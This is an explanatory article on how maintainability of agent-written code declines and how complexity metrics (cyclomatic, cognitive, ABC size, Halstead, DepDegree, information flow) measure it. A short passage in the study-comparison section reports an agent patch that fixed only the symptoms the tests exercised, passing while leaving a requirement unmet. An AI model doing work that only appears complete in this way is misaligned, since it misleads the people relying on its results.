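# Maintainability of AI-written code: how it declines, how complexity is measured, and how checks can reject poor changes

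## Maintainability and why passing tests do not show it

Maintainability is how easily and safely programmers can change a codebase, the body of source code behind a piece of software. It differs from correctness, because a program can do everything its users want and still be slow and risky to change. Since early 2025, a growing share of new code has come from coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop to finish a software task. People who use these agents mostly judge the code by whether it passes its tests, which check what the program does now but don't measure how hard the program will be to change.

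*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) is a programmer's account of building an analytics dashboard with several agents. It distinguishes maintainability from functional correctness and from what it calls architectural fitness (speed, security, usability). It lists two early signs of trouble: small adjustments touch more and more files, and changes start to break things that used to work.

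### One edit or six

For example, an online shop might add 20% sales tax to a price in six places: the cart, the invoice, the refund, the quote, the receipt and the monthly report. In one version of the program, all six call a single function that does the calculation.

```python
def with_tax(price):
    return round(price * 1.20, 2)

cart_total = with_tax(cart)
invoice_total = with_tax(invoice)
# refund, quote, receipt and report also call with_tax
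```

The other version repeats the formula each time.

```python
cart_total = round(cart * 1.20, 2)
invoice_total = round(invoice * 1.20, 2)
# refund, quote, receipt and report repeat the formula
```

A customer could not tell the two versions apart, and both pass a test suite that checks all six totals. A test suite is a project's whole collection of automated tests, which are small programs that each run part of the software on a fixed input and compare the result with an expected answer.

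Then the tax rate rises to 22%. In the version with the shared function, a programmer edits one line, but in the other they have to find and edit six. Suppose they update five of those lines and the five matching tests, but miss the monthly report. The report still adds 20% and its old test still checks for 20%, so the whole suite passes even though the shop's accounts are wrong.

The repeated formula is a clone, which is code that repeats other code exactly or in structure. Clones are a common code smell, a pattern that often signals a design problem, though the code may work. However, two formulas that agree only by coincidence should stay separate. The five additional edits needed each time the tax rate changes are technical debt, the extra future work caused by code that is harder to change than it needs to be.

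Unlike tests, static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find the six copies that the tests miss. Type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, and linters, which match code against a list of rules, are both static tools. But *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* reports that each new set of rules turned up irrelevant findings as well as real problems, and warns that many aspects of quality depend on meaning, which static analysis cannot catch.

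The same dashboard had real cases of the six-edit problem. Each of its three backend endpoints (the addresses at which the server answers requests) had its own, almost identical route file, so any general change, such as a new approach to logging, would have meant editing all three. When the programmer changed how users pick a date range, the agent had to edit over 40 files because the code passed the same few parameters separately at every level. An agent had earlier created an object to bundle those parameters but never followed through on using it. This is one person's project, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

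*Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a developer who reviews changes to a fifteen-year-old project of over a million lines, argues that maintainability matters as much as before, even if an agent can edit forty files in a few minutes or regenerate all the code. In a maintainable project, each change requires someone to review and touch less code, so a model has less text to read. The essay also argues against regenerating code that already works. Existing code, even if an agent wrote it, has been through review, testing and real use, and users have come to rely on details that nobody wrote down, such as the order of items in an output file. Regenerated code has no such track record. This second argument seems stronger, because cheaper models reduce the cost of reading code but don't replace the lost track record.

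Agents may also work worse in bad code. According to *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, an agent in a tangled codebase may look in the wrong place for an existing implementation, or miss a duplicate and create an inconsistency. Researchers can test this, and some now measure maintainability by letting an agent build on the code and counting how often it succeeds.

### What a coding agent does in one task

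A person gives the agent a task, typically a bug report or a request for a feature, along with access to the repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. The agent then goes through roughly these steps:

1. It searches the repository and reads the files that look relevant. In a large project this is a small part of the whole.
2. For a bug, it often writes a reproduction test, which fails for as long as the bug is there.
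3. It edits one or more files.
4. It runs the tests, and often a type checker and a linter, and reads the error messages.
5. If something fails, it edits again and reruns the checks.
6. When the checks pass, it stops and hands over its work, usually as a pull request: a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

Both versions of the shop program satisfy that stopping rule. Nothing in the loop measures how much work the next change will take. If the agent's search does not find the file that contains `with_tax`, the agent may well write the formula again, and every test will pass.

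The linter in step 4 may not help. The dashboard's programmer used ESLint, a common linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, and had to switch on its limits on file length, function length, the number of a function's arguments and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), because they were off by default. A team can also add a complexity gate to the loop, which automatically rejects a change when its complexity scores break a set limit, but most of this evidence concerns agents working without one.

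Passing tests is imperfect evidence even of correct behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews how researchers judge automatic bug fixes, from older repair programs to today's agents. Work on the older programs showed that a patch can pass the tests because it fits only the tested cases or because the test setup is faulty. Agents make judging fixes harder because they write their own tests and use the results while searching for a fix. The checks that guide the work then overlap with the checks meant to judge it, and a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

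The benchmarks that researchers use to compare models mostly count a change as successful once it passes the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a prominent example, SWE-bench, which gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and asks for a change that fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. Models have become better at producing working changes, but the benchmark does not measure whether those changes are maintainable.

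*Needle in the Repo* (2026) tries to fill the gap. It points out that a patch can pass its target tests while duplicating logic, bypassing an existing abstraction (shared code that the project built for that job) or scattering a small feature across unrelated modules. Each of its test cases gives the agent a natural request that involves several files. The benchmark then runs hidden functional tests along with structural probes, which check how the agent built the change, so it can report when a patch passes the functional tests but fails the structural probes.

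### How much code agents write

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. The filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). It also states that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. It also does not state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits.

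Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. It also put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter at 8 times the 2024 level, but cautioned that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The jump from 8 to 45 times in one quarter is steep enough that some of it may come from a change of measure. The earlier figure describes a typical engineer's merged code, while the later one is an average of contributed code, which a few people running many agents could raise.

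Anthropic describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology, so its figures are probably near the top of the range. The best current number for software at large comes from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests (some 110 million) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Pull requests are proposed changes, and people may have reworked or rejected many of these.

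Academic counts are somewhat older and use different units. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as co-author credits, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects and had built a large proportion of them almost entirely. Adoption has been slower in critical open-source software, the code that much other software depends on, where aiworld.eu (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. These counts miss any agent that leaves no trace.

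Robbes and Matricon also found that commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help are larger than those people make alone. This matters for maintainability because human reviewers have traditionally been the ones who notice the sixth copy of a formula. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

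Critics of agent-written code tend to treat three claims as one: that the code is worse than human code when first written, that a codebase gets worse as agents keep editing it, and that this decline causes failures. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Showing that agent code is worse from the start requires a person and an agent to do the same task from the same starting point. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) does this with a framework named CodeThread, which uses chains of two pull requests. The first change has a human version and an agent version, and an agent then attempts the second change on top of each. In one example, both versions of the first change pass their tests, but the second change succeeds on the human code and fails on the agent's. This is much better evidence than an impression of untidiness, because it tests whether the next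 change works.

How AI-written code compares with human code may depend heavily on when it was written. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. These are opinions from employees of the company that sells the model, but they are still a reason to check which models a study used before applying its result to current ones.

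Even if AI-written code were as maintainable as human-written code when first written, codebases could still decline. Human-maintained codebases also get worse with age, and an engineer who merges many times more code at the same quality per line adds technical debt many times faster. The dashboard's programmer also found that agents usually do not tidy up unprompted, even when they repeat a piece of code for the third or fourth time. Measuring decline requires following one codebase through a series of changes, preferably alongside a human-written history of the same project. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, tracks such a series, and *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) provides the human comparison.

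In that comparison an agent attempts the same later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. One case shows how a flaw can go undetected until a later task. An early task required certain names to work throughout a module. The developers' patch met this requirement, while the agent's patch fixed only the symptoms that the tests exercised. Both passed the tests for that task and for the next one. Later the agent had to make the program accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded on top of the developers' patches, but on top of its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because code unrelated to the task used undefined names.

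The claim about failures is the hardest to establish, because it requires connecting poor structure to bugs, outages or security flaws and ruling out other explanations. More code contains more bugs, and a team in a hurry may both rely on agents and check their work less. It is also unclear whether poor structure is the main cause of failures. In CodeThread, the clearest predictors of a follow-up that failed only on agent code were subtle differences in how the code validated its input and handled errors. Similarly, the agent's patch in the weekday case left a requirement unmet, but the code may not have been tangled. A metric that counts branches or clones could give such a patch a good score.

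## What cyclomatic complexity counts and what it misses

Cyclomatic complexity is the best-known metric that counts branches, and the ESLint limit that the dashboard's programmer had to switch on is based on it. McCabe (1976) proposed the metric in *A Complexity Measure* as a way to find the parts of a program that would be hard to test or maintain.

### From a function to a number

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph, a diagram of the order in which a function's statements can run. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. This function works out a delivery charge:

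```python
def delivery_charge(items):
    charge = 4
    for item in items:
        if item.heavy:
            charge += 5
    return charge
```

Its graph has five nodes:

1. `charge = 4`
2. the loop's check for another item
3. the test `item.heavy`
4. `charge += 5`
5. `return charge`

There are six edges. Node 1 leads to node 2. Node 2 leads to node 3 if there is another item and to node 5 if there isn't. Node 3 leads to node 4 for a heavy item and back to node 2 for a light one. Node 4 leads back to node 2.

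McCabe's formula is

V(G) = E − N + 2P

where E counts the edges, N the nodes and P the separate graphs (a single function has just one). Here that gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. The quicker method is to count the decision points and add one. The loop and the `if` make two, so the answer is again 3.

The 3 is the number of linearly independent paths. One such set contains the paths for an empty order, one light item and one heavy item. If we write each path as a list of how often it uses each edge, every other path is a combination of these three. For example, the path for two heavy items is twice the path for one heavy item minus the path for an empty order. McCabe counted independent paths because a loop can make the total number of paths infinite.

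The 2 in the formula comes from an imaginary edge that joins the function's exit to its entry, turning each path into a closed circuit. A standard theorem gives the number of independent circuits as E − N + P, and adding one edge per function raises it to E − N + 2P. The score for several functions together is the sum of their separate scores.

A compound test such as `if a and b` adds two to the cyclomatic complexity, because it does the same job as one `if` inside another. A switch, which compares a value with a list of N cases, adds N − 1. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) points out that tools don't all follow the same counting rules, so two tools can give the same function different scores.

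### Testing effort and the limit of 10

In the 1970s some companies controlled complexity by limiting program length, to 50 lines at IBM and two pages at TRW. McCabe objected that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements, which has a cyclomatic complexity of 26, could have 33.5 million distinct paths (2 to the power of 25), and that testers would probably only ever try a small percentage of them.

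McCabe intended programmers to use the score to decide when to split a module and the minimum number of paths to test. If they tested fewer paths than the score, they either needed more tests or could remove some decisions. McCabe also warned that testing every independent path would not prove a program correct. Watson and McCabe later built a full testing method on the measure in *Structured Testing* (1996).

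The limit of 10 came from practice. On projects that McCabe advised, programmers calculated the score as they wrote and had to split or redo any module that went above 10. McCabe called this limit "reasonable, but not magical" and exempted large case statements. The paper's main evidence linking high scores to troublesome code is a set of 24 Fortran routines from a real-time graphics system, ten of which scored between 16 and 64. The team had picked these routines because they were troublesome, and its own ranking of their reliability closely matched the ranking by score. The match is encouraging, but it comes from one project, and McCabe did not check whether ranking the routines by length would have worked as well.

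In Landman and colleagues' collections of open-source software, 97% of Java functions and 86% of C functions fall below the limit.

### Where the score goes wrong

Code without branches scores 1, however long it is. Tashtoush, Al-Maolegi and Arkok (2014), in *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study*, note that 10,000 lines that run in sequence get the same score as a single line. Even a short function of this kind can be easy to break:

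```python
def invoice(order):
    total = order.subtotal
    total = total - order.credit
    total = total * 1.20
    order.credit = 0
    return total
```

Swapping the second and third lines of the body makes the shop subtract the customer's credit after tax instead of before. Moving `order.credit = 0` to the top makes the customer lose the credit. The score is 1 in every case, because cyclomatic complexity ignores the order of assignments and the values that variables hold.

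A flat switch, by contrast, can score high even though it is easy to read. A function that uses a twelve-case switch to turn a month number into a name scores 12, which is over the limit. Replacing the switch with a lookup table lowers the score to 1. Shepperd's 1988 review, *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, reports an argument that the two versions need about the same amount of testing because both have the same boundary cases to check.

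Nesting doesn't affect the score either. These two functions decide whether an order earns a free gift, and they always give the same answer.

```python
def gift_flat(order):
    if not order.member:
        return False
    if order.total < 100:
        return False
    if order.returned:
        return False
    return True

def gift_nested(order):
    if order.member:
        if order.total >= 100:
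            if not order.returned:
                return True
    return False
```

The flat and nested versions both have three decision points, so both score 4. For testing, this seems right, because each has four paths. But someone reading the flat version can forget each condition after passing it, while someone reading the nested version has to remember all three to know when the innermost line runs. The score also leaves out `else` branches, which Shepperd considers a serious omission only if the metric is meant to capture how hard code is to understand.

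The original definition also leaves out exception handling, the code that runs when something fails. *The Cross Cyclomatic Complexity* (Tremblay and Petrillo, 2020) notes that Java's `try`/`catch` blocks don't raise the score, even though each `catch` is another route through the function.

Finally, the score does not measure the links between functions. If each of the six totals in the sales tax example has its own branch-free function, the version that repeats the formula has a combined score of 6. The version with the shared `with_tax` function has one more function and so scores 7, which is worse even though this version is easier to maintain. Shepperd worked out that, in general, each new function adds a point to the total, and sharing code saves points only if that code contains branches. Researchers measure links with separate coupling metrics, which Mens (2016) describes in *Research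 trends in structural software complexity*. The simplest metric counts how many other modules a module refers to.

### Whether it adds anything to code size

Longer functions have more room for branches, so critics have long suspected that the score is an indirect way of counting lines. Shepperd concluded from the early studies that this is true for much software. In over a third of those studies, lines of code predicted outcomes such as errors or development time better than the score did. Tashtoush and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.85 between the score and lines of code across 505 C modules from a NASA science instrument.

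Landman and colleagues defend the score with much more data, covering 17.6 million Java functions and 6.3 million C functions. They used R², the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line fit on length accounts for. For single functions, they found an R² of 0.40 in Java and 0.44 in C, and their 2017 *Corrigendum* adjusted the C figure to 0.43. Most of the 33 earlier papers they collected had reported values above 0.5, and several 0.9 or more.

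Much of the gap probably comes from summing scores. Many earlier studies compared whole files, and when Landman and colleagues summed the scores and lines of all functions in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik, 2014), an earlier version of the work, had already suggested that summing was the main cause. Every function contributes at least one point, so a file with more functions has a higher total even if none of them branch. For whole systems, a 2013 study that Landman and colleagues cite found a correlation of nearly 1. If a codebase's total complexity rises after a team adopts coding agents, that may show little more than that the codebase has grown.

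The remaining disagreement is about the shape of the relationship between the McCabe score and lines of code. When Landman and colleagues took logarithms of both, R² for single functions rose to about 0.7. They do not conclude that the McCabe score is redundant, because a good fit between logarithms may still predict the actual scores badly. Shape of Code's *Halstead McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) disagrees, arguing that the relationship is clearly non-linear and that researchers are wrong to assume a straight line. It fits curves to 730,000 functions from 47 Java projects, and reports that formulas containing the McCabe score give much the same results when a value calculated from lines of code replaces it.

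Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on which functions are included. Half of the Java functions have three lines or fewer and can hardly branch, so ranking the whole collection by length gives a similar order to ranking it by score. R² drops to 0.30 among the longest 10% of Java functions (20 lines or more) and to 0.21 among the longest 1%. Some of that drop comes from the narrower range of lengths, but the scores also spread out more as functions get longer. The score therefore seems to add the most information for long functions, where it can distinguish a plain list of assignments from code with many conditions.

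Averaging cyclomatic complexity across functions is a poor way to use it. About 65% of the Java functions score 1, while the highest score is 4,377. Mens warns that averages of such lopsided data can mislead, and a few badly tangled functions would hardly move the average of a large codebase. Setting a limit for each function avoids this problem.

### Cognitive complexity, rule by rule

In *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, Campbell (2023) accepts cyclomatic complexity as a measure of testing effort but rejects it as a measure of how hard code is to understand. Campbell's replacement, cognitive complexity, adds points where control flow departs from top-to-bottom order, and adds more when those breaks are nested.

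| Construct | Points | Extra point for each level it is nested | Makes the code inside it count as nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if`, conditional expression, loop, `catch` | 1 | yes | yes |
| switch with all its cases | 1 | yes | yes |
| `else if`, `else` | 1 | no | yes |
| run of the same logical operator | 1 | no | no |
| `goto`, or a `break` or `continue` to a label | 1 | no | no |
| each function in a recursive cycle (functions that call themselves or each other) | 1 | no | no |
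| function defined inside another function | 0 | no | yes |
| top-level function, `try`, `finally`, early `return` | 0 | no | no |

Campbell gives a reason for most of these choices. A switch adds one point because it compares a single value with a fixed list, whereas the tests in an `else if` chain can compare any values. An `else` gets no extra points for nesting because the reader has already done that work at the `if`. Early returns add no points because they often make code clearer. Each run of the same logical operator adds one point, so `a and b and c` adds one and `a and b or c` adds two.

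In `gift_flat`, each `if` is at the top level and adds 1 point, for a total of 3. In `gift_nested`, the first `if` adds 1, the second adds 2 because it is inside one other `if`, and the third adds 3 because it is inside two, for a total of 6. Cyclomatic complexity gave both functions 4. A third version could join the three conditions with `and` in a single `if`. That would score 2, one point for the `if` and one for the run of `and`s, while its cyclomatic complexity would still be 4.

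Campbell compares a four-way switch with a function that adds up prime numbers. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the switch has a cognitive complexity of 1 and the prime function has a cognitive complexity of 7. The prime function gets 1 point for a loop, 2 for a loop inside it, 3 for an `if` inside both, and 1 for a jump back to the outer loop.

Deep nesting raises the cognitive complexity score quickly. A stack of n nested `if` statements adds 1 + 2 + … + n points, or n(n + 1)/2, so seven of them add 28. That exceeds the default limit of 25 in LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a check for C and C++ code. Without nesting, it would take 26 `if` statements to exceed the limit. Limits vary between tools, and a report from Code Climate, a code-analysis service, used a limit of only 5.

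Unlike cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity doesn't add a point for each function, so moving code into a new function doesn't raise the total, and totals for larger units are more meaningful. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) measured twelve real Java classes (a class is a group of related functions and data) with both metrics. One class had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a cognitive complexity of 0. A cognitive complexity of 0 means the class had no branches, so the 110 points must have come from many simple functions.

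The weights rest on judgement. Campbell calls it "intuitively obvious" that nested code is harder to follow, which is plausible, but intuition doesn't show that a third-level `if` is three times as hard as a top-level one. Tremblay and Petrillo call the measure arbitrary and note that its weights came without empirical support. Decades earlier, Shepperd had objected more generally to metrics that rely on intuition, because programmers whose intuition about complexity is reliable don't need a metric, and unreliable intuition can't show that a metric works. When Esposito and colleagues asked 216 early-career developers to rate the twelve classes, both metrics predicted the ratings only modestly.

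Cognitive complexity corrects how cyclomatic complexity treats nesting and switches, but it still measures only control flow. The `invoice` function, where moving one line loses the customer's credit, has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0. A loop that changes ten variables scores the same as a loop that changes one, although ABC size and counts of data dependencies are meant to capture that difference. Apart from recursion, calls between functions add nothing to the score, so the metric can't distinguish the six copies of the tax formula from the shared function.

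### The Maintainability Index

Some tools combine several metrics into one number. The Maintainability Index, where higher is better, is the usual example:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(L)

Here C is cyclomatic complexity, L is lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. V is Halstead volume, a measure of code size based on the number of operators and operands (such as variable names and constants).

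The maintainability index gives branches very little weight. Ten more decision points lower it by 2.3, about as much as the line-count term alone lowers it when code gets 15% longer. Longer code usually lowers the index further by raising Halstead volume (V), which follows length closely, with a correlation of 0.87 in Tashtoush and colleagues' NASA data. This is why Shape of Code describes the Halstead and McCabe terms as a complicated way of counting lines.

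A composite score also doesn't show why it changed. If the index falls by ten points, the programmer can't tell whether to shorten the code or simplify its conditions. Tremblay and Petrillo quote an argument that a single number probably can't express complexity, and that teams should control complexity with several checks, each covering a different aspect.

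## Metrics that count state

A program's state is the set of values that it holds at a given moment and can change as it runs, such as the customer's credit in the `invoice` function. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity do not measure state. Other metrics come closer by counting the places where code sets, reads or passes on values, but none of them counts the possible states.

### Why state makes code hard to follow

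*Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006) argues that state is the biggest cause of complexity in most large systems, followed by control flow. The paper uses "complexity" for whatever makes a system hard to understand and "state" only for values that can change. Its example is a support desk that tells callers to restart the program, which often works because it returns the program to a state in which it behaves properly.

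Each independent true/false flag doubles the number of possible states. If a shop records an order's progress with four such flags (`paid`, `shipped`, `cancelled` and `refunded`), there are 16 combinations. A single `status` variable with five named values (placed, paid, shipped, cancelled and refunded) allows only five states. If the shop needs only those five, the other eleven combinations of flags are errors, such as an order that is refunded but was never paid. Code that reads the flags has to handle those errors unless no other code can create them. Adding a fifth flag would give 32 combinations, while adding a sixth status would give only six states. Separate flags still make sense for independent facts, such as whether an order needs gift wrap and whether it needs express delivery.

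Moseley and Marks conclude that testing a system in one state reveals nothing about how it behaves in another. That is a little too strong, since most of a program's state has no effect on any one function, but the tester still has to know which part does. In practice, testers start the program in a clean state and assume it would behave the same way later. People who read the code have a similar problem, because they work through it case by case, and more states mean more cases. Even when a function keeps no state of its own, if it calls one that does, readers have to know that state to understand the caller.

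Control flow adds to the difficulty because most languages run statements in the order they appear, whether or not the order matters. Moseley and Marks give an example of three assignments that share no variables. A reader has to check all three before concluding that their order is irrelevant. When statements do share variables, as in `invoice`, the order can change the result.

Their third cause is the amount of code. They treat it mostly as a side effect, because much code exists only to manage state or control flow, but note that it is the easiest to measure. The blog post *compound complexity* (2011) quotes a passage from the paper about how these causes lead to duplication. If state, control flow or code volume hides an existing function, programmers tend to write it again, especially under time pressure.

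Moseley and Marks support these claims with reasoning and examples, not measurements. Their reasoning about the number of states is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty in a real codebase comes from state.

### Two functions of the same length

The function `complete_order` fills in an order at checkout, and `can_ship` decides whether the shop can send it.

```python
def complete_order(order):
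    order.subtotal = add_up(order.items)
    order.discount = find_discount(order.subtotal, order.customer)
    order.net = order.subtotal - order.discount
    order.tax = find_tax(order.net, order.country)
    order.shipping = find_shipping(order.weight, order.country)
    order.total = order.net + order.tax + order.shipping
    order.number = next_number()
    order.status = "placed"
    send_receipt(order.email, order.total, order.number)

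def can_ship(order):
    if order.total <= 0:
        return False
    if order.weight > 30:
        return False
    if order.country != "UK":
        return False
    if order.status != "paid":
        return False
    return True
```

Both functions have ten lines. `complete_order` has no branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1, while the four `if` statements give `can_ship` a cyclomatic complexity of 5.

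However, `can_ship` is probably easier to change. A programmer can reorder its four tests without changing the answer, and the function changes nothing elsewhere in the program. In `complete_order`, most lines rely on earlier ones. If someone moves the tax line above the line that sets `order.net`, the shop charges tax on its previous value, perhaps from an earlier version of the basket. The function also changes eight fields that other parts of the program may read.

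### ABC size

Fitzpatrick (1997), in *Applying the ABC Metric to C, C++, and Java*, proposed ABC size as a replacement for counting lines, which depends on layout. The article shows one search function that takes 5 lines in a concise style and 15 in a spacious one. ABC size combines three counts:

- A is the number of assignments, including shorthand such as `+=` and `++`.
- B is the number of branches, by which Fitzpatrick means jumps forward out of the current scope. In practice these are function calls.
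- C is the number of conditions. Each comparison adds one, as does each bare true/false test and each keyword such as `else`, `case` or `catch`. The word `if` adds nothing, because the test that follows it already counts.

The size is the length of a vector with these three components:

ABC size = √(A² + B² + C²)

`complete_order` has eight assignments, six calls and no conditions, so its size is √(64 + 36) = 10. `can_ship` has four conditions and nothing else, so its size is √16 = 4. This reverses the ranking by cyclomatic complexity.

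Fitzpatrick advises against publishing the size without the three counts, here ⟨8, 6, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 0, 4⟩. The counts add up across functions, but the sizes don't. For example, a function with three assignments has size 3 and a function with four calls has size 4, but a file that contains both has size 5. Squaring lets the largest count dominate. Adding an `if` with one comparison to `complete_order` would raise its size from 10 to √101, which still rounds to 10.0. A limit on ABC size is therefore a poor way to catch new conditions in a function that already has many assignments.

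A tool can calculate ABC size from the text of a function without tracing how values move through the code. In C and C++, it has to expand macros first, because a macro can contain an assignment or a comparison. The calculation takes little enough compute for tools such as abcop to run it on AI-written code at every change.

ABC size is a crude measure of state, though. It gives a temporary variable the same weight as a field that the whole program shares. If `complete_order` kept its eight results in ordinary local variables, its size would still be 10, even though no other function could change them. Fitzpatrick's rules for Java do skip declarations marked `final`, which stops a variable from taking a new value, so a Java version with eight `final` variables would score 6. ABC size also counts some changes of state as calls instead of assignments, such as `order.items.append(gift)`, which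 changes the order.

Fitzpatrick called the metric a measure of size that gives no information about complexity. The original evidence for it was a test in which eighteen developers ranked C++ functions. Their rankings matched ABC size better than they matched line counts, but the results were unpublished when the article appeared. Fitzpatrick also assumed that the three counts have comparable scales, and accepted that a weighted sum might work better.

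### Halstead volume

Halstead volume, the size measure inside the Maintainability Index, also counts more than branches. Its operators include function calls as well as symbols such as `+` and `=`. In the form that Mens gives, the volume is

V = N log₂ n

where N is the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of different ones. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one symbol out of n, so V is the length of the code in bits if every symbol takes the same space. The line `total = price + tax` has five symbols, all different, and a volume of 5 × log₂ 5 = 11.6. The line `total = total + total` also has five symbols but only three different ones, so its volume is 7.9.

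To calculate the volume, a tool only needs to split the code into symbols. There is no standard list of which symbols count, so scores from different tools may not match. One reasonable choice is to count names, constants, calls, `if`, `return` and the signs for assignment, arithmetic and comparison, and to treat `order.total` as one name. `complete_order` then has 41 symbols, 23 of them different, and a volume of 185. `can_ship` has 26 symbols, 15 different, and a volume of 102.

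Volume reflects state only indirectly, because code that uses more variables tends to have more symbols. A constant counts as much as a variable that changes on every line, and reordering the lines does not change the result.

Halstead also used these counts to estimate the mental effort of writing a program. Effort is the volume multiplied by a difficulty term, which is the number of different operators times the total number of operands, divided by twice the number of different operands. *A Software Physics Analysis of Akiyama's Debugging Data* (Funami and Halstead, 1975) calculated effort for nine modules of a real system and found a correlation of 0.98 with the number of bugs. Akiyama, who collected the data, had found correlations with bugs of 0.83 for program length and 0.92 for the number of decisions plus calls, a count close to B plus C in the ABC metric.

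The improvement from 0.92 to 0.98 is weak evidence. Akiyama's data did not include operators and operands, so Funami and Halstead estimated them from length, decisions and calls. For example, they set the number of different operators to a third of the number of decisions, plus the number of calls, plus 64. With only nine modules, choices like these could easily account for the difference. Funami and Halstead also interpreted effort as a count of mental steps, which they took programmers to perform at about 18 per second. Flater (2018), in *'Software Science' revisited*, a technical note from the US standards agency NIST, finds the counts more plausible as properties of the code than as unobservable mental events.

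### Data dependencies

Unlike ABC size and volume, a count of data dependencies depends on which lines use which values. A data dependency is a link from a place where a variable is set to a place where that value is used. In 2010 Beyer and Fararooy, in *A Simple and Effective Measure for Complex Low-Level Dependencies*, proposed counting these links and called the result DepDegree. The calculation has three steps:

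1. Build the function's control-flow graph.
2. For each variable that a statement reads, find every assignment that could have supplied the value. An assignment qualifies if some path leads from it to the statement without another assignment to the same variable on the way. Values that exist when the function starts count as assignments too.
3. Draw a link from the statement to each of those assignments. DepDegree is the total number of links.

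Their simplest example swaps the values of two variables, once with arithmetic and once with a temporary variable:

```python
# with arithmetic
a = a + b
b = a - b
a = a - b

# with a temporary variable
temp = a
a = b
b = temp
```

Each line of the arithmetic version reads two values, so its DepDegree is 6, while each line of the version with the temporary variable reads only one, so its DepDegree is 3. Both have three lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1, but the version with the temporary variable is clearly easier to follow.

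If each field of the order counts as a separate variable, the nine lines in the body of `complete_order` have 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 0, 0 and 3 dependencies, for a total of 15. Each test in `can_ship` reads one field, for a total of 4.

Branches affect DepDegree when they leave more than one possible source for a value. Beyer and Häring (2014), in *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties*, show this with a short program that adds `b` to `a` and then caps `a` at 10 with an `if`. This program has three dependencies. Moving the addition after the `if` raises the total to four, because the addition may then read either the original value of `a` or the 10.

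DepDegree can also rate code with more branches as simpler. Beyer and Fararooy compare two functions that check whether two pairs of numbers are equal. The version that returns as soon as the answer is determined has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a DepDegree of 8. The other version stores its answer in a variable until the end and has a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a DepDegree of 11. Beyer and Fararooy prefer the early returns because they leave the reader with less to remember, and cite psychological research showing that people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

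Beyer and Häring cite a 2012 study by Katzmarski and Koschke in which DepDegree matched programmers' opinions better than cyclomatic complexity did. They also prove that DepDegree has nine formal properties that the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed for complexity metrics. One is that reordering statements can change the score. These properties rule out some badly behaved metrics, but they can't show that code with a lower score is easier to maintain.

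A count of links also doesn't show whether the links are right. The `invoice` function has a DepDegree of 5, and that stays the same if the shop subtracts the credit after tax or sets the credit to zero before using it. The list of links would be more useful to a reviewer than the total, because in the second case it would show that the subtraction now takes its credit from the line `order.credit = 0`.

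The count also doesn't separate private values from shared ones. In slides for their paper, Beyer and Fararooy repeat the swap with variables that the whole program can reach, and the scores are still 6 and 3. Function calls can also make the count harder to compute. `complete_order` passes individual values to the functions it calls, but if it passed the whole order, a tool would have to inspect each of those functions to find which fields they change.

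### Information flow between functions

*Software Structure Metrics Based on Information Flow* (Henry and Kafura, 1981) measures how information moves between functions. Information flows from function A to function B if A calls B, if A returns a value that B uses, or if another function passes A's output to B. It also flows if A writes to a shared data structure that B reads, a connection that a list of function calls would miss.

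A function's fan-in is the number of direct flows into it plus the number of shared data structures it reads. Its fan-out is the number of direct flows out of it plus the number of shared data structures it updates. Henry and Kafura combine them with the function's length in lines:

complexity = length × (fan-in × fan-out)²

Fan-in times fan-out is the number of possible routes from an input to an output. Henry and Kafura square this product because they believe complexity grows faster than the number of connections. If fan-in or fan-out is 0, the score is 0, however long the function is.

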